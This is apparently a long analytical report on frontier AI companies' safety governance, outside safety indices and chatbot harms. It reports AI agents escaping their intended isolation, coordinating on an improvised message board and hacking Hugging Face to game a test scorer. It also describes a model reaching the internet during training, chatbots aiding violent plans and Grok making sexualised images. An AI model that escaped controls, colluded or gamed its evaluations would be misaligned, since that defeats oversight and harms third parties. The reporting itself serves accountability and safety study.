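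OpenAI changes its safeguards when a model moves from research to use by staff. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because, as 日本時事新聞 reports, it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models look for ways out of the isolated environment. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, so before staff get access, it tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions and whether people can monitor it.

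OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would not have helped much in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do. The more important change for that failure is that OpenAI's systems now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

The September incident also shows that a safety case can be useful even when it is wrong. OpenAI's argument for continuing the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the incident had exposed a gap in its network restrictions. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Because OpenAI had written both down, it could see which part of the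 argument needed fixing.

A few days later, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents, called safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It was still working on a framework for this. A safety case would give staff much more power to object if OpenAI had to stop whenever an assumption failed than if managers could rewrite the assumption and continue.

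Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, but the company's top leadership can reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that in 2024 the committee became independent of management and gained the authority to delay launches. If executives overrule a safety employee, the committee could therefore still delay the launch, if it learns of the disagreement in time. It would help to know how often leaders have rejected the advisory group's recommendations and how the committee responded.

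### Promises that changed

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google adopted AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

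Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its ethics team in 2021, told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people. The old promise was easier to check, because a contract to build an AI weapon would have broken it. Under the new principles, critics would have to show that the oversight was inadequate or the weapon unlawful.

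Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework, originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, regardless of what competitors did. A new version in February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes safety goals and regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while competitors went ahead.

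Critics answer that the old promise mattered most when a company had serious competitors, since a company without them loses little by pausing. Kaplan's argument is strongest if a pause would only let a more careless company take the lead. But the argument would also justify continuing at almost any level of risk, as long as a competitor was worse.

The new goals are easier to adjust than the old commitment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has met or significantly changed. One goal from February was to build an internal system that could find ways past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027 and says it succeeded on 6 October. The original wording stays online, so readers can see whether a goal has changed.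 However, Anthropic itself judged that it had met this goal, and missing such a goal would not break a promise.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow development on its own, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The company paused general releases a month later, which is some evidence against the last point. But its new policy gives its leaders much more freedom to decide when a pause should end.

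Anthropic's structure is supposed to make that decision less commercial. As a public benefit corporation, the company must weigh the long-term benefit of humanity against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can appoint most of the board and is run by people with no financial stake. But the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them.

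In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would still keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) links the change to pressure to release models quickly. Twelve former employees had just argued in a court brief that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners.

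For example, suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 70% and still block more than the rival. It could argue that this adds little risk, because attackers will use the rival's model anyway. But if the rival then fixed its filter, OpenAI's weakened filter would become the easier target. The exception is much safer if OpenAI has to restore its old standard when the rival improves.

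OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again. It told Axios that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That's a good reason to revise it, and a rule may well need more detail once OpenAI has had to use it. But Astra had just become the first model to trigger the strictest level, so critics have reason to compare the old and new versions closely.

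The law may not prevent OpenAI from weakening these rules. OpenAI has a separate governance framework that covers what California and the European Union require, and it says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. Regulators may be able to punish the company for violating the governance framework, but they have less power over promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

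### Anthropic's refusal of military uses

In the same month that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it kept a limit on how the military could use its model, Claude. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

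When Anthropic refused to remove the restrictions, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. This label discourages defence contractors from using a supplier's products, so it threatened much more than one contract. President Donald Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A judge temporarily blocked some of the measures in March, but Anthropic still listed the dispute among the risks it disclosed to investors in October, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

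This is the best evidence that a frontier lab will sometimes accept a large loss to keep a limit. Anthropic had set the limit before the dispute and knew roughly what the government would do. The refusal may also have helped it recruit staff and win customers who admired the decision. It evidently did not ruin Anthropic, which became the most valuable AI start-up, worth nearly $1 trillion, before it listed its shares.

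Refusing a customer also puts less of a company's business at risk than pausing development. Anthropic lost government business but could keep building better models and selling them to everyone else, whereas a long pause in training would threaten its position in the whole market. The refusal is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic treats restrictions on use, but weaker evidence that it would stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

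OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day and said the deal included similar limits. Anthropic's refusal may have helped to establish a standard if those limits work. Otherwise, the military can use OpenAI's models in ways that Anthropic would not allow with Claude.

### How far to trust a company's own account

Statements that embarrass a company are the most believable. OpenAI had little reason to invent the two and a half hours it took to stop a training run, or Anthropic to exaggerate its security failure. Prospectuses also deserve more trust than blog posts, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. This is unusually frank, since most companies' filings rarely mention harm to society, but listing a risk also protects the company if investors later claim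 they weren't warned.

Companies have more freedom over what they leave out. Any OpenAI employee can propose disclosing an incident, but if people disagree, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI's own leaders. Readers can therefore learn a lot about the incidents OpenAI describes without knowing how many it kept private.

Outside investigators can partly solve this problem. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the Hugging Face break-in, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's version alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports independent assessments and calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before release.

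An assessor with access to internal records could also check claims that the public cannot. It could compare the computing power that safety teams requested with what they received, using the same definition every quarter. It could count how many models failed a launch review and find out whether the staff who failed them were still reviewing models a year later.

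## How outside assessors grade the companies

Outside assessors rarely see a company's internal records, so most grade what companies publish and how they answer questionnaires. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest assessment and compares leading AI companies twice a year. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for policies to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and it hopes that making companies easy to compare will create "reputational pressure" to improve. Three narrower assessments cover what companies disclose, what their safety frameworks commit them to, and whether they kept their promises to the White House.

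### How the AI Safety Index works

The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, which the institute chose mainly because their models are among the most capable. It has 37 indicators, each about one practice or result, such as whether independent experts test a model before release. The institute groups the indicators into six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** how companies test their models for dangerous capabilities.
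- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** the quality of the published policies.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability:** company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** what companies disclose, and how they respond to proposed regulation.

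The institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter 2025 edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. It looks for practices where public evidence can show differences between companies, so it leaves out some important ones. For example, the index doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

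The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

A panel of seven experts then graded the evidence. Six are academics, and the seventh runs Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. A written scale describes what each letter grade requires. For instance, a safety framework earns a C if it outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

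The institute converted the reviewers' letter grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, and averaged them to get each domain score. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

### The grades in summer 2026

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
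|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
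| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by only 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Two of the eight winter reviewers had left the panel and one new reviewer had joined, which could easily account for this change. Anthropic's score has barely moved since the Future of Life Institute gave it 2.64 in summer 2025.

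The larger changes are harder to dismiss. xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half their score, while Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Meta answered this survey but not the winter one, while xAI answered only the winter one. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to credit. But Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, and xAI faced reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a mass scale, so the survey probably explains only part of the change.

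The three leading companies did best on information sharing. Only Anthropic published both the standing instructions it gives its models (system prompts) and a full description of how it wants them to behave. On risk assessment, two reviewers credited OpenAI with testing for the widest range of dangers, but none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model the institute examined. These trials compare how well people carry out a harmful task with and without help from the AI. Reviewers also found almost no independent checking of the companies' own tests, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers.

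On governance, reviewers thought Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- even though the company had dropped its commitment to pause. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine, with a named officer in charge and outside review of some risk reports. A thorough policy can therefore earn a B- after losing its most important promise. Readers who mainly want to know whether Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model will need the reviewers' comments as well as the grade.

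### One indicator from evidence to grade

One of the four existential-safety indicators covers safeguards for models that a company's own staff use. A model with access to company systems could sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere even before its public release. The institute looked for specific safeguards that start at specific levels of capability. It gave no credit for general statements about monitoring or for research that a company had no stated plan to use.

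OpenAI supplied the most concrete evidence. It had described a system that monitors everything its internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. But it also told the Future of Life Institute, as it had in the winter survey, that outside safety tests had finished only after many staff were already using the model.

Anthropic had promised to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, including from its own employees. It listed some stricter controls only as recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind said it would add safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, if it judged the risk from internal use unacceptable. Meta promised regular reports on that risk. Z.ai had published no plan but told the institute it kept logs of internal use for at least 30 days and checked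 them for abnormal activity. The institute found no public plan at the other four companies.

Reviewers read this evidence alongside the other three indicators, which cover each company's overall strategy, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant research publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and nine from Meta. Each reviewer gave one grade for the whole domain. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F.

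Nobody outside the panel can tell how much the internal safeguards affected these grades. OpenAI's rise from a D in winter to a D+ might reflect the new monitoring system, the $7.5 million it had given to outside alignment research, or the change of reviewers. Meta and Z.ai received the same F as Mistral, which had no public plan for monitoring internal use.

The institute's recommendation that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before giving many staff access is more useful than the letter grade. A month later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and by November it required a safety review before staff could use a new model. The index may have had little influence on this change, since the break-in gave OpenAI a much stronger reason to make it. But the panel had identified a real weakness from public evidence and a survey answer.

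### How weighting changes a ranking

The index gives each domain equal weight. The table uses two invented companies, scored from 0 to 4, to show how much this can matter.

| Domain | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 3 | 2 |
| Current harms | 1 | 3 |
| Safety frameworks | 3 | 2 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 1 |
| Governance and accountability | 3 | 2 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 2 |
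| **Score with equal weights** | **2.5** | **2.0** |
| **Score if current harms count for half** | **1.9** | **2.4** |

In the last row, the other five domains count for 10% each. The companies tie when current harms count for a third of the total, and B leads at any higher weight. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager might reasonably give current harms more than a third of the weight, while a government worried about losing control of AI might give them less.

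The weight given to each domain makes little difference to the top three places in the real index. Anthropic leads in five domains and ties with OpenAI on letter grade in the sixth, and OpenAI's letter grade is at least as good as Google DeepMind's in all six. The order lower down depends more on the weights. Reviewers gave Meta a D- for current harms, partly because of its record on children's safety, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-. If current harms counted for half of the total, both Chinese companies would overtake Meta.

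### Assessments with other aims

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, grades companies only on what their safety frameworks commit them to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%.

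All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so even Anthropic could improve greatly by adopting commitments its competitors have already made.

SaferAI had helped G42 of Abu Dhabi, one of the 12 companies, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this, but it is still a conflict of interest. The scores also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

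SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the Future of Life Institute's panel put Google DeepMind well ahead. Meta's framework made firmer commitments on monitoring after release and explained in more detail how a catastrophe might happen. Google DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The panel also gave credit for research and testing, where Google DeepMind is much stronger.

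*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores 13 companies on how many of 100 kinds of information about their models they publish. The average score was 40, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant fall from the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers made several indicators harder to meet and added companies they had never scored. Two of the new companies, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, each scored 14. According to the same Stanford article, they disclosed nothing about their models' risks or how they reduced those risks.

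A high transparency score doesn't mean a company's practices are good. A company could get credit for publishing the details of a poor safety test, though outsiders would then be able to criticise it.

The fourth assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 or 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults. They answered yes only if the company had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, the average company scored 53%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%.

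Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But they had promised to protect the weights, not to publish how, and a detailed description might help thieves. Some of the companies also do little model development of their own. The zeros therefore show that the public can't check whether companies kept this promise, but not that 11 of them broke it. The Future of Life Institute faced the same lack of evidence and left the subject out, which avoids unfair zeros but means that a company with terrible security loses no marks for it.

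OpenAI's scores of 83% on its White House commitments and 33% from SaferAI are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI can get credit for testing its models with outside experts even if its framework includes little detail on who may overrule the results. A single percentage quoted as evidence that a company is safe or unsafe therefore needs an explanation of what it measures.

Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study, and both were among the top six for their White House commitments. xAI did badly in every assessment that included it. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both found that companies had weakened earlier commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have replaced it.

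This agreement would be stronger evidence if the four investigations were independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for the safety-frameworks domain, although its own panel chose the grades. Two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both the transparency index and the White House study. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that the team had finished the scores by then.

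### When disclosure looks like safety

Suppose two companies run the same 20 safety tests and get the same results, but one publishes all 20 and the other publishes three. The first will get a better grade, although its model is no safer. A company can also publish commitments that it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation, even though the company had promised in its framework to share test results.

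The assessors accept much of this objection. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't always distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. SaferAI replies that companies should publish these commitments anyway, because frameworks exist partly to let outsiders hold companies to account. Wang, Huang and colleagues argue that companies could reveal more without harming their finances or security. These are good reasons to mark companies down for secrecy, but a low mark still doesn't measure how dangerous a company's services are.

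Survey answers have a similar weakness, because honesty can make a company look worse. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework. Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. OpenAI may have been furthest behind, or it may have defined "fully implemented" more strictly. The survey also asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers.

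An assessor with access to internal records could check these answers. If companies' results on such checks usually matched their public grades, those grades would deserve much more trust.

### The panel and the institute

Several of the seven reviewers were already worried about catastrophic risk. David Krueger works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, and Stuart Russell has long warned about losing control of it. The institute says it chose people for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but admits that their backgrounds shape their judgements. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might ask why existential safety counts for a sixth of the grade.

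Removing that domain would change the grades only slightly, with Anthropic rising to a B-, OpenAI returning to a C+ and Google DeepMind staying at a C. The panel's views also vary. One reviewer complained that companies' risk assessments defined danger too narrowly and were out of touch with real harms, including deaths.

Reviewers' freedom to choose what matters may be a bigger problem. They explicitly considered military work only when grading Anthropic, although Anthropic had refused some military uses and xAI had promised to supply the military "without ideological constraints". Counting military work could hardly have lowered xAI's grade for current harms, which was already an F, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use. Publishing each reviewer's grades, even without names, would show whether a C came from general agreement or from an A and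 an F.

The institute's campaigning creates another possible bias. It chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, though the reviewers do the grading. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Another is the company's stance on AI safety laws, so a company could lose marks for opposing a law it sincerely thought was badly written. The institute's best defence is that it publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers who reject these indicators can ignore them and judge the rest.

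Reviewers' public comments call for more caution than the evidence sheets do. Russell said in July that companies planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so" (quoted by the Future of Life Institute). Anthropic's pause on general releases in November is evidence against his claim, at least for one company.

### What a grade would have to show

The institute says its reviewers grade against absolute standards, so every company could in principle get an A. That answers the complaint that the index only ranks companies against each other, but it doesn't show that an A is safe enough or a C+ too dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

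To earn a B on the existential-safety scale, a company needs technical plans that are likely to prevent a catastrophe. If nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, even a company that spent half its budget on the problem might deserve a D. The low grade would then reflect the state of the science more than the company's effort. The Future of Life Institute addressed this in its winter edition, saying that a company should either present a credible plan for controlling such systems or make clear that it doesn't intend to build them.

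OpenAI told the institute that it already has a public plan, and pointed to "How we think about safety and alignment", a document that sets out principles such as using several layers of defence and keeping humans in control. The institute's staff read it and reported finding "no explicit strategy" for ensuring control. The two sides disagree about whether a set of principles and a research programme amount to a plan.

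The institute also looked for numerical limits on the chance that a company's control or alignment measures would fail, and found none at any of the nine companies. If OpenAI published a limit of one in 10,000 per year, critics could argue that it was too high or that the company's tests couldn't support such a precise claim, which they can't do with a grade such as D+.

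## What happens in use: tests, incidents and lawsuits

Researchers can use a chatbot as a customer would to find out whether it will give a safe answer to a teenager in crisis, which the company's published policies can't show. Incidents and lawsuits add evidence about what a company knew before something went wrong and who could have prevented it.

### Tests with invented teenagers

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues tested 25 of the most visited chatbots. One researcher, posing as a teenager in crisis, had three conversations with each chatbot, one about suicidal thoughts, one about sexual assault and one about drug use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was in each.

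They judged the responses of general assistants appropriate in 25 of 30 conversations (83%). Companion chatbots, which people use for company, responded appropriately in only 10 of 45 (22%). The assistants suggested a specific source of help 73% of the time and the companions 11%. Only nine of the 25 services checked users' ages, and asking for a date of birth counted as a check. The paper includes no replies from the companies. They tested each chatbot only once per crisis, so the results are better evidence about the two types of chatbot than about any single product.

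The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports a sample of more than 700 responses. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that, on average, the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence 12% of the time. Meta AI helped in 97% of responses, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76%.

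The Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that ChatGPT assisted 61% of the time and includes the companies' replies. Meta said it had fixed the problem. Google said the researchers had tested an older model that no longer ran its Gemini chatbot. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" but said it had since strengthened its safeguards.

Some of the help was easy to find elsewhere, such as the campus maps ChatGPT offered to a user who had asked about school violence. But the chatbot missed a fairly obvious warning in the user's question.

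A Canadian test from June 2026 gave Meta a very different result. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, made 420 attempts to talk four companies' systems into producing harmful content over several messages, and 35% succeeded. The success rate was 67% with Gemini's public app, 38% with ChatGPT's and only 5% with Meta AI, which blocks many requests before the model can answer. Meta may have improved greatly in six months, or its filter may be better at catching the Canadian researchers' requests than CCDH's. Repeating the earlier test on the current product would help show which.

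A chatbot can also have a low rate of harmful content and still fail to help people in distress. In the Canadian test, Meta AI cut off a conversation about self-harm, which counted as a success. Brewster's paediatricians would probably have marked that response down if it didn't direct a suicidal teenager to other help.

Chatbots have become better at responding to direct statements about suicide but still miss hints, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, three of ten therapy and companion bots supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity", although all ten had responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence.

 

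A larger test from November 2026, *SAFE-Teen* (2026), covers 18 versions of various chatbots, which failed 43.3% of the time on average. When the researchers added a standing instruction written with teenage users in mind, the rate fell to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and those involving romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. Such an instruction takes little effort to add, so a company that knows a user is a teenager has little excuse for leaving it out. But even with the instruction, the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. More effort on known methods would fix some of these faults, but others may need better methods.

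### From a percentage to a number of people

A rare problem can affect many people if enough of them use the service. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The post doesn't give the number of users, but Dataconomy (2025) puts it at more than 800 million a week. At 800 million, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

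The estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of these users were probably in distress before they opened it, and it may have helped some of them. The estimate is also uncertain, since a program that searches for rare conversations will flag some harmless ones and miss some serious ones.

OpenAI also reported that a new version of its GPT-5 model gave good responses in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The 9% failure rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people a week get bad responses from ChatGPT.

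If only 5% of real conversations about suicide are as hard as the test, and the model fails in 9% of those and 0.5% of the rest, it would fail in about 0.9% of all these conversations. With one conversation per person, that would be about 11,000 people a week, roughly a tenth of the first answer. The real figure could also be higher, because people have long conversations with many chances for a bad response, and some may talk in ways the test's designers didn't foresee.

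A response that failed the test isn't necessarily harmful. A program graded the responses against OpenAI's own definition of good behaviour. When clinicians judged responses for the company, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

OpenAI separately estimated that poor responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in actual use. This estimate is more relevant than the test, but the company didn't publish the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 3.5% would leave far more people with poor responses than a fall from 1% to 0.35%.

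OpenAI released the earlier version of GPT-5 in August 2025, only two months before the improved one. It could evidently make large improvements quickly, so perhaps it could have made some of them before the August release.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document states that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report.

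Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The same document banned descriptions of children under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had thought about what to allow. Meta's reviewers still approved a rule that the company couldn't defend in public, although reviewers can miss a few lines in 200 pages.

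Meta had also been warned. *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. In January 2026, a New Mexico court released internal documents from a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. According to the filing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, let minors use AI companions even though safety staff had warned that the companions could have sexual interactions (Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026)).

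Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that, according to the same documents, Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports Stone's reply that the state's account was inaccurate and relied on selected information.

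If the filing is accurate, staff identified a particular danger and proposed a particular safeguard, and an executive with the power to adopt it refused. Resignation letters from the frontier labs have lacked evidence of this kind. The full exchanges might show that he had a better reason than the excerpts suggest, such as a plan for a different safeguard.

Three days before the documents became public, Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready. The suspension also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers (Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026)). Meta therefore had a stronger safeguard available, but didn't use it until more than five months after the Reuters report.

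A jury later found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The lawsuit also concerned sexual material and propositions that children received on Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict may not be about the chatbots.

### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

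xAI could hardly have been unaware of the risk. In August 2025, a journalist at The Verge had tried the "spicy" setting on Grok's video tool and got a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. Meta's guidelines, for all their faults, told its own image generator to reject requests for naked pictures of Swift. At least one competitor had therefore foreseen the problem and written a rule against it.

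CNN reported, citing an unnamed source, that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. In the weeks before the scandal, three members of xAI's small safety team announced that they were leaving. Their departures don't prove that anyone overruled them, and it would help to know whether they tested the image-editing feature before its release.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Within a week, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. But Reuters reporters who tried Grok afterwards could still get sexualised pictures, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

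Outside researchers were also late to respond. A summary of CCDH's work from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme, describes current research as "reactive" and gives Grok as an example. The estimate of 3 million images shows the scale of the failure, but it came too late to help the people pictured.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI ran many copies of the models as agents, which work through a task on their own. It had intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

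*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept their cheating. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had already worked out how to generate those.

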